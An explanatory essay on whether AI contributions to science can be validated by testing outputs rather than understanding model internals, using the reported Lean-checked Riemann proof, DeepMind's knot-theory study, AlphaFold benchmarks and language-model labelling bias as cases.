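# Can scientists validate AI contributions to research by testing outputs, without understanding the model's reasoning?

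## Checking an answer and understanding where it came from

Scientists now use artificial intelligence to predict the shapes of proteins, classify objects in telescope images, diagnose disease and prove theorems. In most of these uses, nobody can follow in detail how the system arrives at its result. Beisbart (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether people are justified in basing beliefs on what such systems produce, and if so, on what grounds. Some hold that a scientific claim should be judged only by testing the claim itself, wherever it came from. Others hold that certain claims are not knowledge until someone understands the computation behind them.

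A result from November 2026 shows how large the gap can be between checking an answer and understanding it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's language model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. He released about 17 million lines of code instead of a conventional paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), independent mathematicians reported the next day that they had run several proof checkers on the code and that all the steps were valid.

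Alpöge also attempted a version for human readers. It ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". His short note sketching the argument made no sense to specialists. One of them wrote to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

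Claude's result is right, and the Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem. Alpöge can describe the course of the search, but nobody knows what happened inside the model. How Claude reached the result is a different question from why the hypothesis is true, though the two are easy to confuse. A mathematician who wants to know why it is true wants an account of prime numbers, and a complete diagram of Claude's workings might not contain one. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that research on explaining AI systems regularly blurs this distinction and presents facts about a model as if they were facts about the world.

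### Why having every weight explains so little

Claude is a neural network, a very large mathematical function built from simple units called artificial neurons. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice of function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With that function, a neuron with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −0.2 outputs 0.4, because 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−0.2) = 0.4. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. An automatic procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a large stock of training examples. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, put the number of weights at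 millions in a typical model and trillions in the largest.

The developers of a network can print out every one of these numbers and, with enough patience, work through the arithmetic that leads from any input to its output. But they don't have a description of what the arithmetic accomplishes. A line of Lean has a meaning of its own, since it states something or invokes something already established, whereas a weight of 0.37 between two neurons in a middle layer means nothing until one knows what those neurons respond to. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts with no evident connection.

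In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook describe how researchers studied a group of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1. The group involves more than 50,000 weights, and the researchers worked out that the neurons together detect curves, using a procedure simple enough to state in a few English sentences. The researchers could already read the weights, but they had to investigate to find that procedure.

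Philosophers call this condition opacity. On Paul Humphreys's standard definition, quoted by Buijsman and Durán, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time, so the same model may be less opaque to its developers than to a biologist who uses it, and less opaque next year than now. *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (San Pedro García, 2024) argues that opacity should be treated as a matter of degree.

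Much depends on the words "epistemically relevant", which mean relevant to whether one should believe the result. Once a program independent of Claude has confirmed each step of a proof, the facts about Claude's weights have little bearing on whether the theorem is true. Philosophers of science similarly separate how someone hits on an idea from what justifies it. But when a model predicts which patients will relapse within five years, nobody can confirm the prediction when it is made, so what the model responds to in a patient's records matters a good deal to whether a doctor should believe it. People may know equally little about the weights in both cases, but that ignorance is a reason for doubt only in the second.

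### Outputs, work records and internals

Someone judging an AI contribution may have access to the outputs, the work record or the internals. The outputs are the finished results, such as a proof, a predicted structure or a proposed drug. The work record consists of the logs, code and written reasoning that the system produces while working. Alpöge's account of the search gives a glimpse of that work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he steered Claude first through an easier version of the problem, then towards a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that a decisive suggestion near the end came from Claude. The internals are the network's weights and its activations, which are the numbers its neurons pass along while it processes a particular input.

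A work record does not show a model's internals, even when it contains fluent reasoning in English, because the written reasons can differ from whatever produced the answer. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of news verification in which 25% of the explanations that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, generated gave incorrect rationales for correct labels.

Output testing means judging an AI contribution by checking what the model produced, without examining how the model computed it. Mechanistic interpretability instead explains a model's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and steps that cause it. Barez and colleagues say such research must study the model's internals and support causal claims, typically by altering a component and observing how the behaviour changes. They add that this requires access to the model's activations and the ability to intervene on them, which users of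 commercial models often don't have.

Some people call output testing "functional interpretability", but the label isn't settled and can cause confusion. Kästner and Crook use "functional understanding" for knowledge of how the components of a trained system work together as a whole, which is close to the opposite of output testing. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, also use "functional interpretability methods" for methods that find faults in a model's internal reasoning.

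### The case that running the model is enough

Shen (2022) offers the most uncompromising defence of output testing, arguing in *Trust in AI* that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting a model. Shen describes four levels of access to a model. At level 0, people don't know the model exists. At level 1, they know about it but can run it only in a limited way. At level 2, they can run it at will on any data and any task, but can't see inside it. At level 3, they can also see what the model has learned and how it makes its decisions. None of the levels covers access to a record of the model's work, perhaps because few models in 2022 produced a useful one.

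For Shen, trust always concerns a contract, which specifies a range of cases, the tasks to perform on them and what counts as success. Assessing trustworthiness means estimating the probability that the model will fulfil the contract, given the available evidence about its behaviour. Anyone who can run a model at will can gather such evidence on any task and any data, and the assessment requires nothing more. Shen concludes that level 2 is sufficient and level 3 is not necessary. Shen also argues that looking inside a model is not sufficient, since programmers test complicated software however carefully they have read the code, and drugs must go through trials however good the theory behind them.

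The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions. If trust is defined as a forecast of behaviour, then evidence about behaviour is enough to justify it. A scientist who thinks that knowledge requires some grasp of the grounds will reject the definition, and the proof gives them no reason to accept it. Even if one accepts Shen's definition, the relevant evidence can be hard to get. Shen separates contracts for which the tester has plenty of real cases, and can simply measure the success rate, from contracts for which the real cases are unavailable or nobody has specified them properly. For the second kind, the tester has to infer how the model will behave on real cases from how it behaves on substitutes, and being able to run the model at will does not help much with that inference.

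Shen partly concedes this, allowing that interpretability can yield evidence from little or no data and is especially good at exposing limitations. Researchers who inspected one image classifier found that it relied on spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, so they could infer that it would do badly on sauce without a spoon. Kästner and Crook give a similar example in CLIP, a model trained to match images with the text that accompanied them on the internet. CLIP classifies an apple as a phone if the apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it. Kästner and Crook write that ordinary reliability testing would not have led anyone to foresee this. Investigating the model revealed neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the behaviour easy to explain and predict.

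Shen could answer that the labelled apple is itself an output test, which anybody with level 2 access could have run. That is true, and I think it is a fair point about what finally establishes a failure. But there are far too many possible images to try them all, and access to a model does not reveal which ones matter.

Lee and colleagues take the objection further. They call benchmark scores "behavioral snapshots" and note that two models can behave identically while one relies on sound computation and the other on brittle rules of thumb. But they argue that interpretability findings need testing too. These findings count as evaluation, in their view, only if they are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and many current ones fall short.

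On the other side, Afroogh and colleagues want qualified experts to verify what AI systems produce, and point out that patients rely on medical expertise without understanding pharmacology. Computational reliabilism, a philosophical theory that Buijsman and Durán summarise, similarly holds that a person may justifiably believe a computer model's result if the model is reliable. Under this theory, signs of reliability include validation, robustness analyses, a history of successful use and expert knowledge. They note that the theory does not settle how to combine these signs or over what range of cases a model is reliable; those details depend on the particular test.

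### Four questions to put to any test

A test's usefulness depends on what claim it checks, whether it is independent of the model, which cases it covers, and whether the result arrives before anyone has to act.

A test may check a different claim from the one people care about, a difference known as a specification gap. Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the code. Human readers must judge whether that conclusion is the Riemann hypothesis, as Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* on the day of the announcement. In this case, the gap was small enough for people to close quickly.

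A check is independent if its result does not depend on the model that produced the claim. Running Claude's code through several proof checkers meets that standard, but asking Claude whether its own proof looks convincing does not. Training data can also make a check less independent. Barez and colleagues report that even a single copy of a test set in the training data can inflate a model's score, so the test partly measures memory.

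A proof differs from other scientific results most in how many cases it covers. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many cases, and a valid proof would establish all of them. A test of a predictive model covers only a finite sample, so the model's performance on other cases has to be inferred. Barez and colleagues note that, for the same reason, behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one.

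The checks on the Riemann proof took a day, and no one was waiting to act on them. But a doctor with a model's five-year prognosis has to choose a treatment now. When a decision can't wait for the outcome, people rely on the model's record in earlier cases, and then they need to know how far a good record justifies trusting the model in a new case.

### What 300 tests without a failure show

A model that passes 300 tests on randomly chosen cases without a failure may still fail on others. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of 300 passes in a row is (1 − p)^300. For a failure rate of 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 0.05. Such a model would pass every test only about one time in twenty, and a worse model would do so less often. Statisticians therefore say that the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The 95% describes how the test performs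 over many uses, not the probability that this particular model's failure rate is below 1%.

By the same reasoning, the upper limit on the failure rate after n tests with no failures is roughly 3/n. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 tests with no failures, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. One failure among the 300 tests would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

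Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on the use. AlphaFold 2 has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, by Beisbart's count. A 1% failure rate across that many predictions would mean two million wrong structures. Selective reporting can also make a model's failure rate look lower than it is. If a laboratory tests twenty models, each of which fails 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of them completes 300 cases without a failure is about 63%. Publishing that model's record without mentioning the other nineteen would badly mislead readers.

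Above all, the limit holds only for new cases drawn in the same way as the tested ones. Shen describes early medical models whose developers trained them on data from one hospital and wrongly concluded that they would perform well at another. Three hundred results without an error at hospital A support a conclusion only about patients there. If hospital B has different scanners or sicker patients, the failure rate there could be 1% or 30%, and researchers couldn't tell which from hospital A's results.

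## Knot theory and protein folding: a model's hints and a model's findings

Scientists can take an idea from an opaque model and then establish it by other means, or they can treat the model's output as the result itself. The AI company DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, has produced a well-known example of each. One of its neural networks helped mathematicians find a theorem about knots, which they then established with a conventional proof. Its AlphaFold models predict the shapes of proteins, and biologists often rely on those predictions when nobody has measured a protein's shape.

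### From a network's predictions to a theorem

To a mathematician, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, and two loops are the same knot if bending and stretching can turn one into the other. Mathematicians tell knots apart using invariants, quantities that are the same for every version of a knot. Some invariants are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. Others are geometric. The space around most knots has a natural hyperbolic geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, and the volume and other measurements of this space are invariants. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected that a knot's geometry carried information about its signature, although no existing theory connected the two.

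They computed invariants for about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million random knot diagrams with 80 crossings. They then trained a small network, with three hidden layers of 300 neurons, to predict the signature from a list of geometric invariants. On knots held back from training, the network gave the exact signature 78% of the time, compared with 25% for chance. It was never off by more than 2, which is the smallest possible error because a knot's signature is always even.

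That result was good evidence of a relationship but gave no hint of its form. To find out which invariants mattered, the team used gradient attribution. A network's loss, L, is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. For each input xᵢ, the team calculated how steeply the loss changes when that input changes slightly, ignored the sign, and averaged the result over all N knots in the dataset:

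rᵢ = (1/N) × Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

A large rᵢ means the predictions are sensitive to that input. Three inputs stood out, all describing the boundary of a tube-shaped region around the knot. Cutting this boundary open gives a parallelogram. One side, the longitudinal translation λ, corresponds to travelling along the knot and is a real number. The other side, the meridional translation μ, corresponds to going round the tube and is a complex number, so its real and imaginary parts count as two inputs. A second network, trained on these three numbers alone, predicted the signature as accurately as the first network did.

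The mathematicians combined the three numbers into a single quantity, which they named the natural slope. It equals the real part of λ/μ and measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle. For the stevedore knot, a simple knot, λ is 3.9279 and μ is 0.7237 + 1.0160i, which gives a slope of about 1.83. Its signature is 0. A more complicated knot with 12 crossings has a slope of about −18.6 and a signature of −8. The slope is roughly twice the signature, and a straight-line model using only the slope also reached 78%, so the network had extracted nothing about the signature that the slope did not capture.

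The team first conjectured that the gap between twice the signature, 2σ, and the slope could never be much larger than the volume of the space around the knot. In symbols, for some constants c₁ and c₂ and every hyperbolic knot,

|2σ − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

This conjecture is false, although several large datasets supported it. The team found counterexamples among about 36,000 further knots, which it generated from braids of a special form chosen to break the conjecture.

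*The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) shows why the bound fails. When q full twists are added to three strands of a knot that run side by side in the same direction, the slope changes by about −9q and the signature by about −4q for large q. The gap between the slope and twice the signature therefore grows by about q, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. No choice of constants can make the bound hold for every q.

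The theorem that the team eventually proved has an extra term:

|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

The injectivity radius becomes small when the space around the knot contains very short closed paths, which heavy twisting creates. Dividing by its cube raises the limit for the knots that had violated the earlier one. The team's calculations show that c must be at least 0.234 and suggest that 0.3 may be enough. The team also proved a version that omits the injectivity radius and instead corrects the slope for certain short paths.

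A second conjecture failed in the same way. A plot of the data had suggested that a signature that is large compared with the square root of the volume always has the same sign as the real part of μ, and hence as the slope. But adding 17q twists to two strands and −8q twists to three others gives a slope of about 4q and a signature of about −2q. The team now conjectures only that exceptions become vanishingly rare as the number of crossings grows.

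These failures show that even 2.7 million examples cannot prove a mathematical conjecture. Heavily twisted knots are rare in a random sample, so the conjecture held for nearly any knot the computer was likely to pick. Davies and colleagues state that what they learn from a network holds only for the distribution of examples they gave it. The team looked for cases that might break the conjecture because it wanted a statement about every knot, which only a proof could establish.

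### How much the network contributed

Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, breaks the knot study into eleven steps and finds machine learning in only two of them, training the network and picking out the three inputs. The mathematicians chose the invariants, invented the slope, found the weakness in the first conjecture and proved the theorem. Davis also doubts that the project needed a neural network. Deep learning does best with images or text, where there are thousands of inputs and no small group of them determines the answer. The knot study had about a dozen inputs, of which three mattered, and the relationship was simple. Davis thinks conventional statistics would probably have found it without a network of some 200,000 parameters.

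The mathematicians' account gives Davis some support. They describe early scatter plots that compared many invariants with one another, in which the most surprising result was a correlation between the signature and the real part of μ. DeepMind (2021), however, credits attribution with guiding Marc Lackenby, one of the mathematicians, to the natural slope. Both accounts can be true, since attribution could have directed his attention to three numbers without suggesting how to combine them.

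Attribution could also have misled him. The theorem depends on the injectivity radius, which attribution ranked among the most important inputs after the top three. The second network had predicted the signature just as well without it. Anyone who took the top three as a complete list of what matters would have missed the quantity that the team used to repair the conjecture.

The neural network did more in the Nature paper's second result, which concerns permutations, the ways of rearranging a list. Each suitable pair of permutations has an associated polynomial and graph, a set of points joined by arrows. According to a conjecture about 40 years old, the graph alone determines the polynomial. Some of the graphs have 362,880 points, too many for anyone to develop an intuition for them. The network predicted the polynomial's coefficients from the graph with accuracies between 63% and 98%.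 When the team gave it a particular part of the graph instead, the accuracies rose to between 95.6% and 99%.

Attribution then showed that arrows of one type were unusually common in the regions to which the network was most sensitive, although the network had not been given the arrows' types. The mathematicians had not expected this, and it led them to a way of splitting the graph in two from which they could prove a formula for the polynomial. They also conjectured that any split of the same general kind would work, and checked this on about three million graphs. If true, it would settle the old conjecture, but as the knot case showed, such a check is not a proof. Davis accepts that ordinary statistics would not have been enough here, but adds that the network needed expert design at almost every stage.

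### Duede's argument that opacity can be irrelevant

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), the philosopher of science Eamon Duede uses the knot study to argue that philosophers worry too much about opacity. He relies on the old distinction between how a scientist arrives at a claim and what justifies it. A network's output may give researchers a reason to pursue one idea rather than another, but they then have to justify the idea by their discipline's standards. In mathematics the standard is a proof, and the proof of the knot theorem does not involve a neural network. The theorem would be just as secure if the network had been badly flawed, or if Lackenby had thought of the slope without it.

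Duede's second example comes from geophysics, where proof is not available. A team divided the ground into blocks five kilometres across and trained a network to predict which blocks would have aftershocks following a large earthquake. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random block that had an aftershock above a random block that did not. Guessing scores 0.5, the best existing theory scored 0.583, and the network scored 0.85. The researchers then found three known physical quantities, including the maximum change in shear stress, that accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. A theory built on those quantities has to be justified independently of the network, by fitting known physics and predicting aftershocks.

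Mignan and Broccardo, in *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction* (2019), matched the network's score with a logistic regression that had two free parameters, so outperforming the old theory did not require deep learning. Davis makes much the same complaint about the knots. The complaint does not undermine Duede's argument, because an idea can be worth pursuing even if a simpler tool would have produced it.

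One objection is that the mathematicians did look inside the network, since gradient attribution uses its weights to calculate how sensitive its output is to each input. Duede replies that the method told them only about the inputs, which they already understood, and that it just saved time, because they could have tried different combinations of inputs and kept the ones that predicted best. This is right for the knots. There are only 220 ways to choose three inputs from twelve, and a network for each choice would take at most a few hours to train on one graphics processor. Someone unable to see the weights could also have measured the sensitivity by changing each input slightly and watching the output.

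The reply is much weaker for the graphs. Nobody could try every way of selecting points from a graph with 362,880 of them, so attribution supplied a clue that trial and error would not have found in any reasonable time. The clue guided the search, but the proof did not depend on it. Together, the two results suggest that inspecting a model can change what scientists discover without giving them more reason to believe it.

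Kathleen Creel, by contrast, argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that scientists are right to want transparency because they need it to explain phenomena and to detect artifacts, which are results caused by a fault in the system rather than by the thing under study. She distinguishes three forms. Functional transparency is knowing which overall procedure a system follows, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that procedure, and run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, with its particular hardware and data. For a trained network, people know the procedure that set the weights but usually not the procedure that the weights carry out.

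One of Creel's examples exposes a limit to Duede's argument. Researchers can use a proof or an experiment to reject a model's bad suggestions, but not to recover good ones that the model filtered out. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, register about 600 million collisions a second, and the system discards all but about 100. Physicists have considered using deep learning to choose which ones to keep. The network would only select material for later study, so on Duede's account its opacity should do no harm. Physicists would soon notice if it kept a dull collision, but if it discarded the only traces of a new particle, nobody would ever examine them.

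Physicists could guard against this by saving a random sample of the rejected collisions, which would be an output test. Another of Creel's examples favours testing, although she uses it to illustrate hidden errors. Cosmologists ran the same calculation in two separately written software packages, noticed that the results differed, and traced the difference to previously unknown coding errors. Comparing the outputs revealed the problem, but finding and correcting the errors required code that people could read, and a neural network has nothing comparable.

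Duede limits his claim to discovery. When scientists treat a network's output as a finding in its own right, he thinks they will usually need access to the network's internal logic to justify it, and that accuracy on test data does not meet the standards of most disciplines. His example is protein folding.

### AlphaFold and the blind test

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. This shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring it can take months or years of laboratory work. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the protein's amino acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins in other organisms. Two positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution are often in contact in the folded protein.

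The main evidence for AlphaFold comes from CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a contest held every two years. *Critical assessment in the age of AI* (Schwartz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have recently measured but not yet published. Contestants receive the proteins' sequences and submit predictions, which assessors compare with the measured shapes. Because those shapes are secret, no contestant can train a model on them or adjust it until its predictions match.

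AlphaFold won in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 won by a very wide margin in 2020. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports results on 87 protein domains, which are compact units of a protein. AlphaFold 2's typical error in the position of the chain's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre. AlphaFold 2's typical error was less than the width of a carbon atom, which is about 1.4 ångströms.

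This check was fully independent, since the answers came from experiments and the assessors had no stake in the model. But the sample was small. Even 87 perfect predictions would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 3.4%, with 95% confidence, and some of AlphaFold's predictions were poor. The sample was also not random, because it consisted of proteins that experimenters had chosen to study and managed to measure.

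AlphaFold 2 also estimates its own accuracy. It gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which predicts how well the distances from that amino acid to its neighbours will match a measured structure. A separate part of the network learns to make this estimate from proteins with known structures. The developers describe scores above 90 as very high confidence and scores below 50 as very low. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021) that 58% of amino acids in human proteins score above 70 and 36% score above 90.

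Since the score comes from the model, it is not an independent check, and biologists should trust it only as far as it agrees with measurements. On average it agrees very well. Jumper and colleagues compared predicted with actual accuracy for 10,795 protein chains outside the training data, and the best-fitting line was almost exactly the line a perfect score would give. But the correlation was 0.76, so individual chains still scatter considerably around it. A score of 90 therefore predicts the average accuracy across many proteins with that score more reliably than the accuracy of any one of them.

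Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues tested this more strictly in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2024). Crystallographers work out a map of where a protein's electrons are and then fit a model of the atoms to it, which leaves room for interpretation. The team therefore compared AlphaFold's predictions directly with 102 maps prepared without reference to any earlier model. The published experimental models had an average correlation of 0.86 with the maps, where 1 is a perfect match, and AlphaFold's predictions averaged 0.56. Many predictions fitted remarkably well, but others were distorted or had whole sections at the wrong angle, including some with very high confidence scores. The team recommends treating all the predictions as hypotheses.

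Following that advice means treating the prediction as a hint instead of a finding. A crystallographer who uses a prediction to help interpret a new map will discover any serious mistake while doing the work, as the knot theorists would have, but a biologist who has only the prediction lacks that check.

### Trust without inspection

Beisbart thinks AlphaFold 2's record justifies believing that its next prediction will be true, or an excellent approximation. The most developed defence of this kind of trust is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek originally proposed for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2018). They accept that most scientific computing is opaque to humans because it has far too many steps for anyone to check. If justified belief required checking every step, hardly anyone would be justified in believing a simulation.

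Durán and Formanek reject that requirement. They draw on process reliabilism, a theory associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, under which a belief is justified if the process that produced it generally leads to true beliefs. People can know it is raining by looking out of the window, even if they don't know how the retina works. Computational reliabilism applies the same idea to computers, using signs of reliability from outside the calculation, such as validation and a history of successful use.

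A high score alone does not justify trusting a model's output. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, discusses a network that two computer scientists trained to sort photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals, with a reported accuracy of about 95%. He argues that this accuracy did not justify believing that a person was a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that the network did not take into account. Durán therefore looks for three kinds of indicator: technical performance, a sound connection with existing science, and scrutiny by the wider research community. AlphaFold does well on all three, since it scored highly in CASP, it predicts a well-defined physical quantity, and thousands of laboratories have had a chance to find errors in its predictions.

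One critic, Paul Humphreys, argues that counting successes is the wrong way to assess reliability when a few errors are grave. A face-recognition system might be right almost every time and still wrongly place an innocent person at a crime scene. Humphreys thinks one such error can be reason to stop calling the system reliable, even though it barely changes the success rate. Durán (2025) takes this objection seriously in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. He answers that such errors occur when some indicator of reliability was missing, incorrect or inadequate, and that users need conditions under which they suspend, revise or override their trust before the harm is done.

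Durán's own example shows how hard it can be to notice that an indicator is missing. The first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software included a module with a good record, but that record came from flights on a different rocket, Ariane 4. Ariane 5 followed a different trajectory, and its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the module allowed. Engineers could have found the fault beforehand by checking the code, but a network has no line of code that specifies which proteins it can handle.

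Other critics doubt that reliability can rest entirely on external signs. Alvarado's *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024) argues that an artifact's internal features are indispensable to its reliability. People trust a thermometer's record partly because they know that mercury expands when heated, and can therefore tell at what temperatures the thermometer will stop working. Duede maintains that trust in deep learning differs from both trust in instruments and trust in experts, and so needs its own justification.

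Reliabilists can accept much of this. Durán calls a method reliable if it would usually give good results over "an appropriate range of cases", so whether a method counts as reliable depends almost entirely on what that range is. For AlphaFold, the phrase "its next prediction" raises the same difficulty, since the next protein might closely resemble thousands in the training data or resemble none of them.

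### Where AlphaFold's record stops helping

The proteins with known shapes are not a representative sample. Schwartz and colleagues report that, until a programme called the Protein Structure Initiative (2000–2015) pushed for more variety, over 70% of newly measured structures had sequences at least 95% similar to ones measured before. Suppose a model succeeds on 98% of near-copies but only 60% of unfamiliar proteins. If 70% of the test cases are near-copies, its overall score is about 87%, and a biologist with an unfamiliar protein can learn very little from that score. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of insect smell receptors, a family with few measured structures, for which AI models are still not biologically accurate in late 2026. Keeping the test answers secret prevents cheating but doesn't make the test cases more varied.

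Proteins that move cause a different problem. Some stretches of a protein have no fixed shape, and AlphaFold 2 usefully signals this by usually giving them low confidence scores. Other proteins switch between two stable shapes. Chakravarty and Porter tested AlphaFold 2 on 98 of these in *AlphaFold2 fails to predict protein fold switching* (2022). In 94% of cases, the predictions matched one of the known shapes and missed the other. The confidence scores gave little warning, since they were moderate to high for 74% of the amino acids in the switching regions. Each prediction was a shape that the protein really takes, so in a sense AlphaFold had not made a mistake. But a biologist who wants to know how the protein works may need both shapes, and comparing one prediction with one measured structure does not show whether the model missed the second.

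In co-folding, newer models try to predict the structure of a protein together with whatever is attached to it, such as a drug molecule. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (2024), Abramson, Adler and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3 placed the small molecule within 2 ångströms of its measured position in about 76% of 428 test cases. They also report that in 4.4% of its predictions on this test, the molecule had the wrong handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one, even though the input specified the correct form. The model also predicts one group of proteins in the closed shape they adopt when a molecule is attached, even when none is.

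These scores don't show whether such models have learned something about the forces that hold a molecule in place or mostly where similar molecules sat in the training data. To investigate, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues gathered 2,600 structures published after the models' training data ended and measured how closely each one resembled something in that data (*Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, 2025). AlphaFold 3 and three similar models did well on structures that closely resembled the training data and much worse as the resemblance decreased. This is consistent with memorisation, but the unfamiliar structures may also be harder to predict.

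In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions* (2025), Masters, Mahmoud and Lill describe a more direct test. They took CDK2, a much-studied human protein, with ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. ATP sits in a pocket of the protein, where particular amino acids attract and hold it. The researchers changed the protein's sequence to ruin the pocket, then used four models to predict the result: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

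In one version they replaced the amino acids lining the pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of what had held ATP in place. All four models still put ATP in the same position. In another version they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket. The predictions remained heavily biased towards the original site, and some had physically impossible overlaps between atoms. The models also kept ATP in the pocket when the amino acids were replaced with chemically dissimilar ones. A model that had learned why ATP binds to CDK2 should have changed its predictions. The results suggest that the models had largely recognised a familiar protein and put ATP in its usual place.

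The models' behaviour is partly defensible. They were trained on molecules that do bind, and a user who supplies a protein and a molecule is implicitly asking where the molecule binds, not whether it does. No natural protein has its entire pocket replaced at once, and nobody measured the shapes of these altered proteins. But the overlapping atoms are errors even without such measurements. Drug designers also need to know what happens when a pocket changes, because tumours and microbes often become resistant to a drug through mutations where it binds. If a model fails to account for the loss of the whole pocket, drug designers have little reason to trust its predictions about the loss of one amino acid.

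Masters and his colleagues found all this without examining the models' weights. They predicted what should happen if the models had learned the physics, and chose inputs for which memory and physics would give different answers. CASP could not have revealed the problem, because on a real protein with a real molecule attached both usually give the same answer. The test does not identify what the models respond to instead. Finding that out might require studying their internals, where researchers have begun to identify recognisable biological features. The results also apply only to the four models tested, all released in 2024, so researchers would have to repeat the ruined-pocket test on any later model.

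## Language-model labels in statistical studies

A biologist who looks up a protein in AlphaFold usually needs that one prediction to be right. Social scientists, by contrast, often have a language model label thousands of texts and then run statistics on the labels, so no single label matters much. For example, a political scientist might want to know whether British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. In the past, trained assistants classified each sentence using a codebook, a written set of rules for assigning labels. A language model can now follow the same codebook far more cheaply.

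Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, reviewed 93 papers about using language-model labels in statistical studies. Of the 85 that recommended the practice, 48 disregarded validation, and the papers that validated their models mostly reported simple measures of performance. Even a highly accurate model can lead a study to a wrong conclusion, because the conclusion depends on which items the model mislabels as well as how many.

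### How accurate labels lead to wrong conclusions

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new antibiotic causes rashes, and has a model read patients' records to see who had one. In truth, 40% of patients get a rash whether or not they take the drug. The model misses 25% of the rashes among treated patients but only 1% among the others, perhaps because the two groups' doctors write their notes differently. It therefore finds rashes in 30% of treated patients and 39.6% of the rest. The drug appears to prevent rashes, even though 94.8% of the model's labels are correct if the groups are the same size.

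*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives a general formula for this bias. Let Z be 1 for patients who took the drug and 0 for the others, and let ε be the model's label minus the correct one. The estimated effect is then off by

Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z)

where the covariance, Cov, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and the variance, Var, measures spread. With two groups, this works out as the average error in one group minus the average error in the other. Here that is −10 points minus −0.4 points, or −9.6 points. A model can even be right on average over the whole dataset and still bias the comparison, if it is slightly generous to one group and slightly harsh to the other.

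A low overall failure rate can hide serious labeling errors, especially when the outcome is rare. For example, 300 tests without a failure would support an upper limit of 1% on a model's failure rate. If two groups are the same size and 2% of each has a condition, a model with a 1% failure rate could miss every case in one group.

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patients for whom a drug raised the risk of a side effect. The true effect was 1.0 on the log-odds scale, meaning the drug multiplied the odds of the side effect by about 2.7. A labeller with 85% accuracy, whose errors were random, produced an estimate of 0.62. A labeller with 93.6% accuracy, whose misses fell mainly on treated patients, produced 0.37, and one with 93.8% accuracy, whose misses fell mainly on untreated patients, produced 1.43. The least accurate labeller came closest to the true effect,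 and its bias was predictable because random errors of this kind pull an estimate towards zero.

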